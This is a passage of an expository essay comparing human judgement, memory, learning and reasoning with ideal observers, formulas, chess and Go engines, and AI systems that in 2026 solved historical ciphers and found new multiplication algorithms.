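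Some experienced managers already use such rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a clothing retailer whose managers assume they have lost any customer who has bought nothing for nine months. This rule correctly classified 83 percent of customers, compared with 75 percent for a sophisticated statistical model.

These results suggest that an expert who ignores a cue isn't always wasting evidence. If the expert has seen too few cases to learn how well a cue predicts the outcome, ignoring it may be the best available choice. But an ideal observer would never do worse with an extra cue, because it would give little weight to a cue whose value was uncertain. The results show that a simple rule can beat using many cues badly, but they don't show how much a better method could extract from those cues.

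They are also a weak defense of the judges in the studies above. Dawes's judges lost to equal weights, which are a simple rule, and the bail algorithm had so many cases to learn from that variance was a minor problem. Take-the-best depends on knowing which cue is most reliable, and Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people need some expertise to use such strategies correctly.

### What experts know that formulas lack

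Meehl himself gave a classic example of the limits of formulas. Suppose an equation predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the equation, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data used to fit it, and anyone can see that the injury will probably keep the professor at home.

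Experts seem to use this kind of information. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks done by experts and 0.03 in tasks done by novices. The experts' other averages were 0.68 for G, 0.74 for R_e and 0.83 for R_s. By the lens model equation, a perfectly consistent model of the experts would gain about 0.09 in correlation with the outcome from its consistency and lose about 0.06 by leaving this information out. This explains why replacing experts with models of themselves helps so little.

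Experts may also be better at finding cues than at combining them. In tasks with more than three cues, people's accuracy averaged 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways, but Karelaia and Hogarth think that working out the cues may be a key to good performance.

A weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula for some tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study in which ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots. The clinicians beat the models of themselves by 0.14 and 0.17 in the study's two comparisons. Five students beat the models of themselves by 0.19, so the advantage didn't depend on professional experience. Models of weather forecasters did exactly as well as the forecasters at predicting temperature and rain.

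People who can overrule a formula may see exceptions where there are none. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm, which used the information in the file to predict what the judges would decide. Ranking defendants by these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Unlike the algorithm, the judges had seen the defendants in court and heard their lawyers. If what they noticed there had been mostly useful, removing its influence would have made the decisions worse.

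## How much people learn from what they experience

The clinicians and judges in the studies above relied on what they had learned from years of cases. Learning is harder to measure than perception, because researchers can't control the evidence a person sees over a lifetime or list everything the person retains. They have instead estimated how much people store in total, measured how quickly students improve with practice, and compared people with machines that learn from a known amount of data.

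### How much a person stores

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score. Landauer compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent studying.

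Landauer estimated that people stored about 2 bits per second from every kind of material. Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so a person who kept up that rate would store 3 billion bits, or nearly 400 megabytes. His estimates that allowed for forgetting were all around 10⁹ bits.

To convert a test score into bits, Landauer imagined that the mind files each picture under a random code. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 pictures. With 10-bit codes there are only 1,024 possibilities, so about 62 percent of the time a new picture's code would match a stored one by chance, and the person would mistake the picture for an old one. With 14-bit codes this would happen only 6 percent of the time. According to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), Landauer's estimates were between 10 and 14 bits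 per picture, and two later experiments gave results in the same range.

The weakest step is the extrapolation from short study sessions to a whole life, which probably makes the estimate too high because few hours of ordinary life offer as much new material as a memory experiment. The tests probably also miss some of what people remember, because they detect only the information needed to pass them. Someone who recognises a photograph may remember far more about it than 14 bits. Merkle adds that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

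Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English speaker must learn about the language, in bits, by calculating how much learning reduces the speaker's uncertainty. Grammar required only 697 bits. An 11-word sentence, for example, can be divided into nested phrases in 16,796 ways, so knowing the right one takes 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. Distinguishing the sounds of English takes about 750 bits, learning the sound sequences of 40,000 words and idioms takes 400,000, and learning roughly how common each word is takes 80,000.

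Word meanings account for nearly all the rest. Mollica and Piantadosi modeled each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and estimated that learning a word narrows its position by about one bit per dimension. At 300 bits each, 40,000 words need 12 million bits. The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a lower bound of 0.8 million bits and an upper bound of 41 million. A person has to learn nearly 2,000 bits a day to reach that total by age 18.

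Nobody knows whether minds represent meanings anything like this, and the blog post *How much information is in a language?* calls the paper's assumptions unconvincing. The formula for meanings also seems to be off by a factor of two. Narrowing a bell curve to a quarter of its width conveys two bits, but the formula takes half the logarithm of the ratio and so gives only one. Correcting this would raise the total to about 3 megabytes, still within the paper's bounds.

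Zheng and Meister set an upper limit on how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. (They describe 10 bits per second as the pace of a champion card memoriser, but at the champion's 17.7 bits per second the total would be 7 gigabytes.) They add 0.8 gigabytes for what a person inherits, supposing that each of the genome's 3 billion bases contributes two bits to the brain's design.

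If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about 5 bits, the brain can hold roughly 50 terabytes, or 10,000 times what a person could inherit and learn.

| Quantity | Source | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 megabytes |
| Everything remembered | Landauer | about 10⁹ | a few hundred megabytes |
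| Most that genes could specify | Zheng and Meister | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Most that a person could learn in 100 years | Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 gigabytes |
| Most that synapses could hold | Zheng and Meister | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50 terabytes |

The 4-gigabyte limit depends on people learning almost nothing except through the narrow channel that governs deliberate behaviour. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which lines ran within a 40-degree range instead of all 180 degrees. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, however many stripes the kittens saw. The general statistics of a scene therefore take very little storage, though this example again leaves out skills such as balance.

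The 50-terabyte figure is also weak. Zheng and Meister call it a vast overestimate because it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would produce a working brain. Memory may also depend on more than synapses. Cook, who favours a theory that cells store memories through the activity of their genes, cites evidence that most of the tiny spines carrying synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks. Cook also cites evidence that fruit flies remember which smell they learned to avoid as larvae, even after metamorphosis has dismantled the relevant connections.

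Even if these estimates are off by a factor of ten, people seem to store far less than their brains could hold, so a lack of space is unlikely to be why they learn slowly. But these totals don't measure how efficiently people learn, because nobody knows how much an ideal learner would have kept from the same experiences.

### How much students gain from each attempt

Online tutoring systems record every attempt a student makes at a skill, so researchers can measure the gain from each attempt. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million of these records from nearly 7,000 students. The records came from 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and language courses from elementary school to college.

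Their model draws a straight line for each student on each skill:

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The starting level and the learning rate are each the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. A typical student started at 65 percent correct, which is 0.62 in log odds (using natural logarithms), and gained about 0.1 in log odds per attempt. After eight attempts, the student would be at 1.42, or just over 80 percent correct.

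Students differed widely in starting accuracy, from about 55 percent correct in the lower half to 75 percent in the upper half, but much less in how quickly they improved. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) converts the original results into the number of practice attempts needed to reach 80 percent correct. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needs about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th needs about 4. A student at the 25th percentile of learning rate needs about 8, and one at the 75th needs about 7.

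Other datasets show the same pattern. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* applied the model to more than 15,000 students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia and again found small differences in learning rate, although it reports that the model estimated some quantities poorly. In general chemistry, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that well-prepared and poorly prepared students had almost parallel learning curves. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), who work for Campus AI, report similar results for 7,161 of its users in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*.

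Lee and colleagues found that the regularity depends heavily on which attempts the analysis includes. They obtained 26 of the 27 original datasets and reproduced the published results. They refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible in 20 datasets. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20, by a median of 118 percent.

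Learning curves usually flatten with practice, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is shallower than one fitted to the first ten. In the original data, some students made a handful of attempts at a skill and others made hundreds. Many tutoring systems also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners leave early and the long records come disproportionately from students who are struggling. Lee and colleagues don't determine how much each effect contributes.

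The correction could increase the typical standard deviation of learning rates by 118 percent, from 0.025 to about 0.055. The average rate in the shortened records was about 0.126. By a rough calculation from these figures, a student who starts at 65 percent correct would need about nine attempts to reach 80 percent with a learning rate at the 25th percentile, and about five with a rate at the 75th. This is a real difference, but it is smaller than the one due to starting knowledge.

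The Campus AI result is also less secure than its size suggests. Beauchesne and colleagues measured the spread of students' estimated learning rates, but when a student has few records, this kind of model pulls the estimate towards the average, which makes students look more alike. After filtering, Campus AI users averaged only 51 attempts each.

In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the model treats whatever students learn from the introductory lesson as starting knowledge. Suppose one student understands a lesson immediately and another understands none of it, but they improve equally with each later exercise. Both would have the same learning rate in the model, even though the first student learned far more from the same course. Learning rates also vary more in some settings. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, the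 fastest learner worked through Python lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest.

*The Myth of the Fast Learner*, from Koedinger's university, Carnegie Mellon, claims only that people learn at similar rates in the right conditions, and notes that the students in these datasets were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. Research on a simpler kind of learning gives some support to the idea that people learn at similar rates. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* tested how people pick up sequences of movements without trying to, and found no participants who were consistently better at it, although the same people differed reliably in working memory.

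However much learning rates truly vary, similar rates don't show that students learn efficiently, because everyone may be wasting about the same share of their practice. Taking seven or eight attempts to go from 65 to 80 percent is slow if an ideal learner could work out the rule from one corrected mistake.

### Forgetting and the timing of practice

People forget much of what they learn. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how much less work it took to learn them again. If a list needs ten readings the first time and five the second, the saving is 50 percent. Ebbinghaus's savings were about 58 percent after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. People remember meaningful material longer. Former psychology students, for example, forget the names of researchers faster than they forget concepts.

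Forgetting isn't always a waste of evidence. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) examined newspaper headlines, speech to children and email. The longer a word or email sender had been absent, the less likely it was to appear again, and this likelihood fell along a curve much like that of human forgetting. A mind that has to choose which memories to keep within easy reach could therefore do well by letting unused ones fade.

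The effect of study timing is harder to excuse. Ebbinghaus found that 38 repetitions of a list spread over three days saved as much later work as 68 repetitions on a single day. By Fisher's definition of efficiency, the crammed practice was 38/68, or 56 percent, as efficient as the spaced practice. An ideal learner with a perfect memory would get the same information from a list whenever it read it. The same brain did much better with a different timetable, so the loss from cramming is avoidable and counts as same-brain headroom.

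The best gap between studying and reviewing depends on how long someone needs to remember. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught more than 1,350 people obscure facts, had them review the facts after gaps of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap was 20 to 40 percent of the test delay when the test came a week after the review, but only 5 to 10 percent, or about three to five weeks, when it came a year after.

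Better timing doesn't improve every kind of learning. Carvalho, Cao and colleagues tested spacing with 1,050 students in 52 middle and high school classrooms (*Improving STEM K-12 Learning Using Optimal Spaced Retrieval*). Spacing helped students remember material they had practised in exactly the same form, but did little to help them apply their knowledge to new problems. It seems to preserve what students took from a lesson without making them draw more general conclusions from it.

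### Children and language models

Language models offer another comparison because developers can count the words a model learns from. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on realistic amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 100,000 times as much text.

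This ratio is a poor measure of how much better children learn, because a large model also learns medicine, law and dozens of languages. The BabyLM competition makes a fairer comparison by limiting models to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a harder version. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words. Given pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail, it gave the correct one a higher probability about 86 percent of the time. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 percent of the time. Much of a child's apparent advantage in grammar therefore disappears when a well-designed model gets a similar number of words.

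The same model did much worse on questions that require basic knowledge of the physical and social world, getting about 58 percent right when guessing would give 50. Children learn such things by watching, touching and asking, so a count of words leaves out most of their evidence. But the model could be trained on the same text many times. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes.

The storage estimate for English gives a rough idea of how much children keep of what they hear. If someone learns 12.5 million bits about English from 100 million words, they learn about an eighth of a bit per word. At one bit per character, a five-letter word carries about 5 bits, so only 2 or 3 percent of the information in speech becomes lasting knowledge of the language. But most of the information in a sentence is about things like dinner or the weather, and even an ideal learner couldn't turn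 that into knowledge of English.

### Learning from one example

People can often learn a new concept from a single example. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5 percent of the time. A program that represented each character as a series of pen strokes was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, and the neural networks tested were wrong at least 8 percent of the time.

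The program already had a lot of information about characters before it was given the new one. Its designers had built in the idea that people draw characters with strokes, and it had learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes usually look like and how they fit together. The people taking part had been reading and writing for years. This knowledge limited what a new character could plausibly look like, so the one example only had to show which of the plausible characters it was.

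A good prior can therefore look like efficient learning. By Mollica and Piantadosi's figures, a learner needs about 300 bits to discover a word's meaning from nothing, but only about 14 bits if they already have 40,000 concepts and just need to match the word to one of them. The second learner needs about a twentieth of the information, even though they are no better at using it.

Some of this knowledge may be inherited. The genome can hold far more than 12.5 million bits, so its size doesn't rule out extensive inborn knowledge of language. Debates about inborn knowledge have mostly concerned grammar, but Mollica and Piantadosi argue that it would be most useful for word meanings, which account for nearly all the information. Grammar's 697 bits are still enough to single out one system from about 10²¹⁰.

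Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a simple video game. They redrew the game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked familiar, but kept the underlying rules the same. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the redrawn version, so most of their speed in the original came from what they already knew. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge they had inherited and how much they had learned in childhood.

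Machines can acquire priors in a similar way. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, trained a neural network on many small artificial languages, which gave it a prior favoring certain kinds of pattern. It could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples. When it was trained on millions of words of English, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network, because the prior matters less with that much evidence.

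### People compared with an ideal learner

To measure how efficiently someone learns, researchers have to compare them with an ideal learner that starts with the same prior, sees the same evidence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) applied this method to children and adults learning invented words from pictures. For example, if someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word might mean Dalmatians or dogs in general.

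If the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers, each example is more probable under a narrow meaning than a broad one. If there are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians, each Dalmatian is four times as likely to be picked if "fep" means Dalmatian as if it means dog, which is 2 bits of evidence. If the learner starts out thinking "fep" is four times as likely to mean dog, one Dalmatian makes the odds even, and three make them 16 to 1 in favour of the narrow meaning.

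People followed this pattern. After one example they often extended the word to other dogs, and after three they mostly kept it for Dalmatians. They evidently took into account that nobody had shown them a different breed, which a learner who only noted what the examples had in common would miss. But Xu and Tenenbaum inferred the prior from people's own judgements of similarity, so the match is weaker evidence of ideal learning than it may seem. The effect also depends on the procedure. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that it disappeared when people saw the examples one after another. Lewis and Frank (2018) found it whether the examples appeared together or one after another, and attributed the conflicting results mainly to the order of the trials.

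Vision experiments allow a stricter comparison, because the experimenter can set the prior. In *Perceptual learning through optimization of attentional weighting* (2004), Eckstein, Abbey and colleagues asked people to find a faint target in one of eight places. The target was one of four known shapes and stayed the same for four trials, with feedback after each. An ideal learner improves from trial to trial as it works out which shape it is looking for. People improved too, but more slowly, and their efficiency relative to the ideal learner fell by 23 percent between the first trial and the fourth.

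Much of the loss came from trials on which people chose the wrong place. They learned nothing from these trials that helped them on the next one, although the feedback showed them where the target was. They relied more on their own previous decision than on the correct answer.

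## How many available conclusions people fail to find

In most of the experiments above, the researchers had listed the possible answers. The chips came from one of two bags, and the faint target was in one of eight places. Outside the laboratory, people have to come up with the possible answers themselves. Someone can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still go wrong because the right answer never occurred to them.

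Suppose a machine tosses a coin twenty times and the results alternate between heads and tails. An onlooker considers only two explanations, an ordinary coin and a coin with heads on both sides. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so by Bayes' rule the onlooker should then be certain that the coin is ordinary. But random tosses of an ordinary coin produce this sequence with probability 1/2²⁰, while a machine built to alternate produces it with probability 1/2, since it could start with either side. The likelihood ratio is 2¹⁹, so the tosses supply 19 bits of evidence that the machine is rigged, but the onlooker can't use that evidence without thinking of that explanation.

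An ideal reasoner with unlimited computation misses no available conclusions, because it considers every hypothesis and works out everything that follows from what it knows, an ability philosophers call logical omniscience. People have to search for hypotheses, plans and proofs, and they often stop too early or look in the wrong place.

### Overlooking causes that are missing from a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how well people notice that an explanation is missing. They asked people to estimate how often various faults would stop a car from starting. The full list included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and several other causes, and ended with "all other problems". People attributed about 8 percent of the failures to that last category.

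Other people saw a list without the ignition and some of the other main causes. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. Only 6 of the 39 missing percentage points went to that category, and people spread the rest over the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Part of the effect may come from a reasonable assumption that the list included the main causes, but the mechanics knew enough to see that it was incomplete.

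### Measuring missed moves in chess

Chess allows a cleaner measurement of missed conclusions. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine which positions can follow, so a player who misses the best move had all the information needed to find it.

Computers have worked out the result of every possible continuation from chess positions with only a few pieces left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these results to find moves that turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Amateurs made many such blunders in these simple-looking positions, and even the world's best players made some. The difficulty of the position, measured by the share of legal moves that were blunders, predicted mistakes better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

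No computer can solve a full board this way, so for ordinary positions researchers rely on a chess engine, a program that estimates how good a position is. Engines give their estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In an example from the blog Chess Village, White is ahead by 1.20 pawns before a move and by 0.30 after it, so the move lost 90 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss is the average of these losses over all their moves.

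The same loss in centipawns matters more in some positions than in others, as Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* explains. The chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a player's expected score with an S-shaped curve fitted to games between players rated about 2,300. On that curve, gaining a pawn raises the expected score from 50 to 59 percent when the position is level, but only from 90 to 93 percent when the player is already six pawns ahead.

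Grandmasters lose 10 to 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) a move on average, according to the gaming site Dot Esports. At 15 a move, a player loses six pawns over 40 moves, which is more than a rook is worth. *Exact, Exacting*, by cynosureChess, describes how Lichess analysed every world championship game since 1886 with the engine Stockfish. In the most accurate game, a draw in 2021, Magnus Carlsen lost 2 centipawns a move and Ian Nepomniachtchi lost 3. In some Victorian games, the two players' averages added up to more than 200. Many club players today are more accurate than that even in bullet chess, where each side has only a minute or two for the whole game, so they often lose less than a pawn a move.

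The figures for 2021 overstate how close champions come to perfect play. The most accurate games were mostly short, and the players exchanged pieces early and reached endings where almost any move would draw. Modern champions also prepare with engines like the one used to grade them. Some moves might have received different grades with a deeper search.

Results against engines give a better idea of the gap. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated d points below an opponent should score

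1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and lists of computer ratings put Stockfish at around 3,600. With a difference of about 720 points, Carlsen would score between 1 and 2 points in 100 games. A master rated 2,300 has about the same advantage over a club player rated 1,600. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines. Still, cynosureChess reports that Stockfish could easily beat the strongest players while running on a mobile phone.

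### What Go players had missed

People have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and professionals have studied it full-time for centuries. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. The next winter an improved version won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, concluded that no human had come near the truth of the game.

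Some of the ideas people had missed were simple to state. Go professionals used to teach that invading a corner at its 3–3 point early in the game was usually a mistake. The new programs did it routinely, and human players have since adopted such moves and improved.

The gap between people and engines is only a lower limit on how much people miss, because engines miss things too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large circular group of stones. A strong amateur who learned to exploit this weakness won 14 of 15 games.

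### Searching one line at a time

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. People examine these sequences one at a time, as Zheng and Meister noted, so they have to leave out nearly all of them. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that the best players in the world thought of better moves from the start than strong amateurs did, without examining many more possibilities.

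Relying on what comes to mind is efficient when a familiar idea is the right one, but it can keep people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, someone can measure 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems of this type, Luchins asked people to measure 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most of them again filled the largest jar and poured off 23 once and 3 twice, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3.

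Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, found the same effect in skilled chess players. They set up a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who spotted the familiar mate said they were looking for something quicker, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the mate they had already found. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter one.

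*Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), by the same researchers, measured the size of the effect. When a familiar solution was on the board, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. The strongest players were the least affected. The players were plainly able to reach the conclusion they missed, and would have done so if they had known less or had managed to put their first idea aside.

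### Conclusions divided between two literatures

Sometimes no single person has all the premises. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that published papers could together imply something none of them stated, and called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's main example was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood flow to the fingers shuts down in the cold. Some papers reported that people with the syndrome tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, the cells that form clots. Others reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups almost never cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) later found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the other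 patients.

Combining papers in this way gives a hypothesis worth testing, not a proof, because a treatment can correct one abnormality in a disease without helping the patient. There are also too many combinations for anyone to check. Ten thousand specialities form about 50 million pairs, and checking each for one minute would take about 400 working years.

### Ciphers that nobody had solved

A coded message can contain enough evidence to reveal its meaning even if the reader never works it out. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits of information. Claude Shannon explained in 1949 how the message itself supplies those bits. A letter of English carries about 3.7 bits less information than a random letter, which helps rule out wrong keys because they produce gibberish. About 24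 letters (88/3.7) are therefore enough to single out one key. An ideal observer would try every key and keep the one that gave readable English. A person can't try that many, so they need a cleverer method or a lot of patience.

In 2026 people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an encrypted letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, gave the positions of French and allied troops. The model took six hours and had only one copy of the letter, a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), so the information needed to read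 it had been in print for at least 57 years.

People had not necessarily spent those 57 years trying to solve the cipher. Church thinks the job could have taken weeks without digital tools, and says historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important work. Church thinks the model mostly contributed persistence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, reported in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Tomokiyo expects some of the others to remain unsolved for years because there is less material to work from. A few may be too short to solve at all.

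### Faster ways to multiply

Mathematics needs no observations, so every unproved theorem is a conclusion that was available from the start. For example, Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, reports that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method of multiplication was faster than the one children learn at school. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one.

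To multiply 31 by 42, the school method multiplies each digit by each of the others, which takes four small multiplications. Karatsuba's method takes three:

- the first digits: 3 × 4 = 12
- the last digits: 1 × 2 = 2
- the sums of the digits: (3 + 1) × (4 + 2) = 24

Subtracting 12 and 2 from 24 leaves 10, so the answer is 1200 + 100 + 2, or 1302. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly, and each split multiplies the savings. For two 1,024-digit numbers, the school method needs about a million small multiplications (4¹⁰), while Karatsuba's needs about 59,000. Any competent merchant of the last two thousand years could have followed this argument.

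Later multiplication methods needed only about n log n steps for numbers with n digits. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that bound in a paper published in 2021, and most experts thought it was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives its running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's" (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). The saving is nil for numbers of any practical size. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the improvement enormous, because the gain, a tiny power of log n, is exponentially larger than any people had made since 1971. Harvey also notes that the new method builds directly on the 2021 one. The few people who understood that method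 in detail had the starting point for five years, but they didn't look for an improvement they believed to be impossible.

Matrix multiplication, where the matrices are square grids of numbers, had received even more attention. With the standard method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8, or 2³, so the exponent is 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies the work by only 7, which lowers the exponent to 2.81. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer for grids of width n has n² entries. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records since then, which fell by about 0.005 in 34 years, from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024.

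Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November a proof that no method can do better. OpenAI also wrote out the result for the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People had therefore missed both a much faster method and the reason the exponent can never reach 2.

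Many experts had expected the answer to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on the question came down to a sense of how the world should be. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2, but he was sceptical because nobody had a strong argument for it (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Such overconfidence is a different error from failing to find a proof, because an ideal reasoner with limited time might also have missed the proof but would not have been so sure of the answer.

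### Whether a brain could have found them

These cases prove that the conclusions were available and that people missed them. How strongly they indicate a limit of human reasoning depends partly on how hard people had tried. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) distinguishes problems that remained unsolved after countless attempts from obscure ones that few mathematicians had looked at. By that standard, matrix multiplication is much stronger evidence of a human limit than the Napoleonic letter is.

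We know a human brain was enough to reach some of the older conclusions, because people reached them. Karatsuba and Swanson had no unusual computing power, and the chess players in the fixation experiment could all have seen the shorter mate. We can't infer the same about the results from 2026, because the machines could search far more than a person can.

It is hard to say exactly how much more. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Three hours is short, which suggests that the model was good at choosing where to look and didn't try everything. But the figure leaves out the computing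 used to train the model on more mathematics than anyone could read. Failures matter too. When OpenAI said in the summer that it had solved ten older problems for under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

After two weeks of very hard work, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable, Harvey understood only a small part of the new paper on multiplication. The model seemed to take in the whole paper in a few minutes and could answer detailed questions about it. If that took five minutes, two working weeks are nearly a thousand times as long.

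The size of a problem alone can also keep people from finding a conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams says it is hard for a person to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best way to multiply it. At that time, nobody had fully settled the question even for 3-by-3 matrices.

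However, people soon reconstructed part of the work. Maier reports that Rafael Pass independently proved that an exponent of 9/4 is attainable, and that three other mathematicians extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. The main idea came from a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s, so human mathematicians had had the tools for decades and could use them once they knew what to look for. But Pass and the others already knew that 9/4 was attainable, which nobody had known in the 57 years since Strassen's first method.

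## How much training and tools improve the same brain

Once they knew that a faster way to multiply matrices existed, the mathematicians who reconstructed it did so with the brains they already had. Researchers can directly measure how much the same brain can improve by testing people, training them or giving them a tool, and testing them again. Some of the gains are very large, but the largest come on tests that closely resemble the training. Programmes meant to improve general thinking have mostly failed.

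### One student's memory for digits

In May 1978 psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University began paying a student, Steve Faloon, to memorise random digits for about an hour a day. He heard one digit a second and then repeated the sequence. The next sequence was one digit longer if he got it right and one digit shorter if he got it wrong. He started with a span of seven digits, which is average. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon report in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that he reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice. He later managed 82, about four times the highest span anyone had previously reported.

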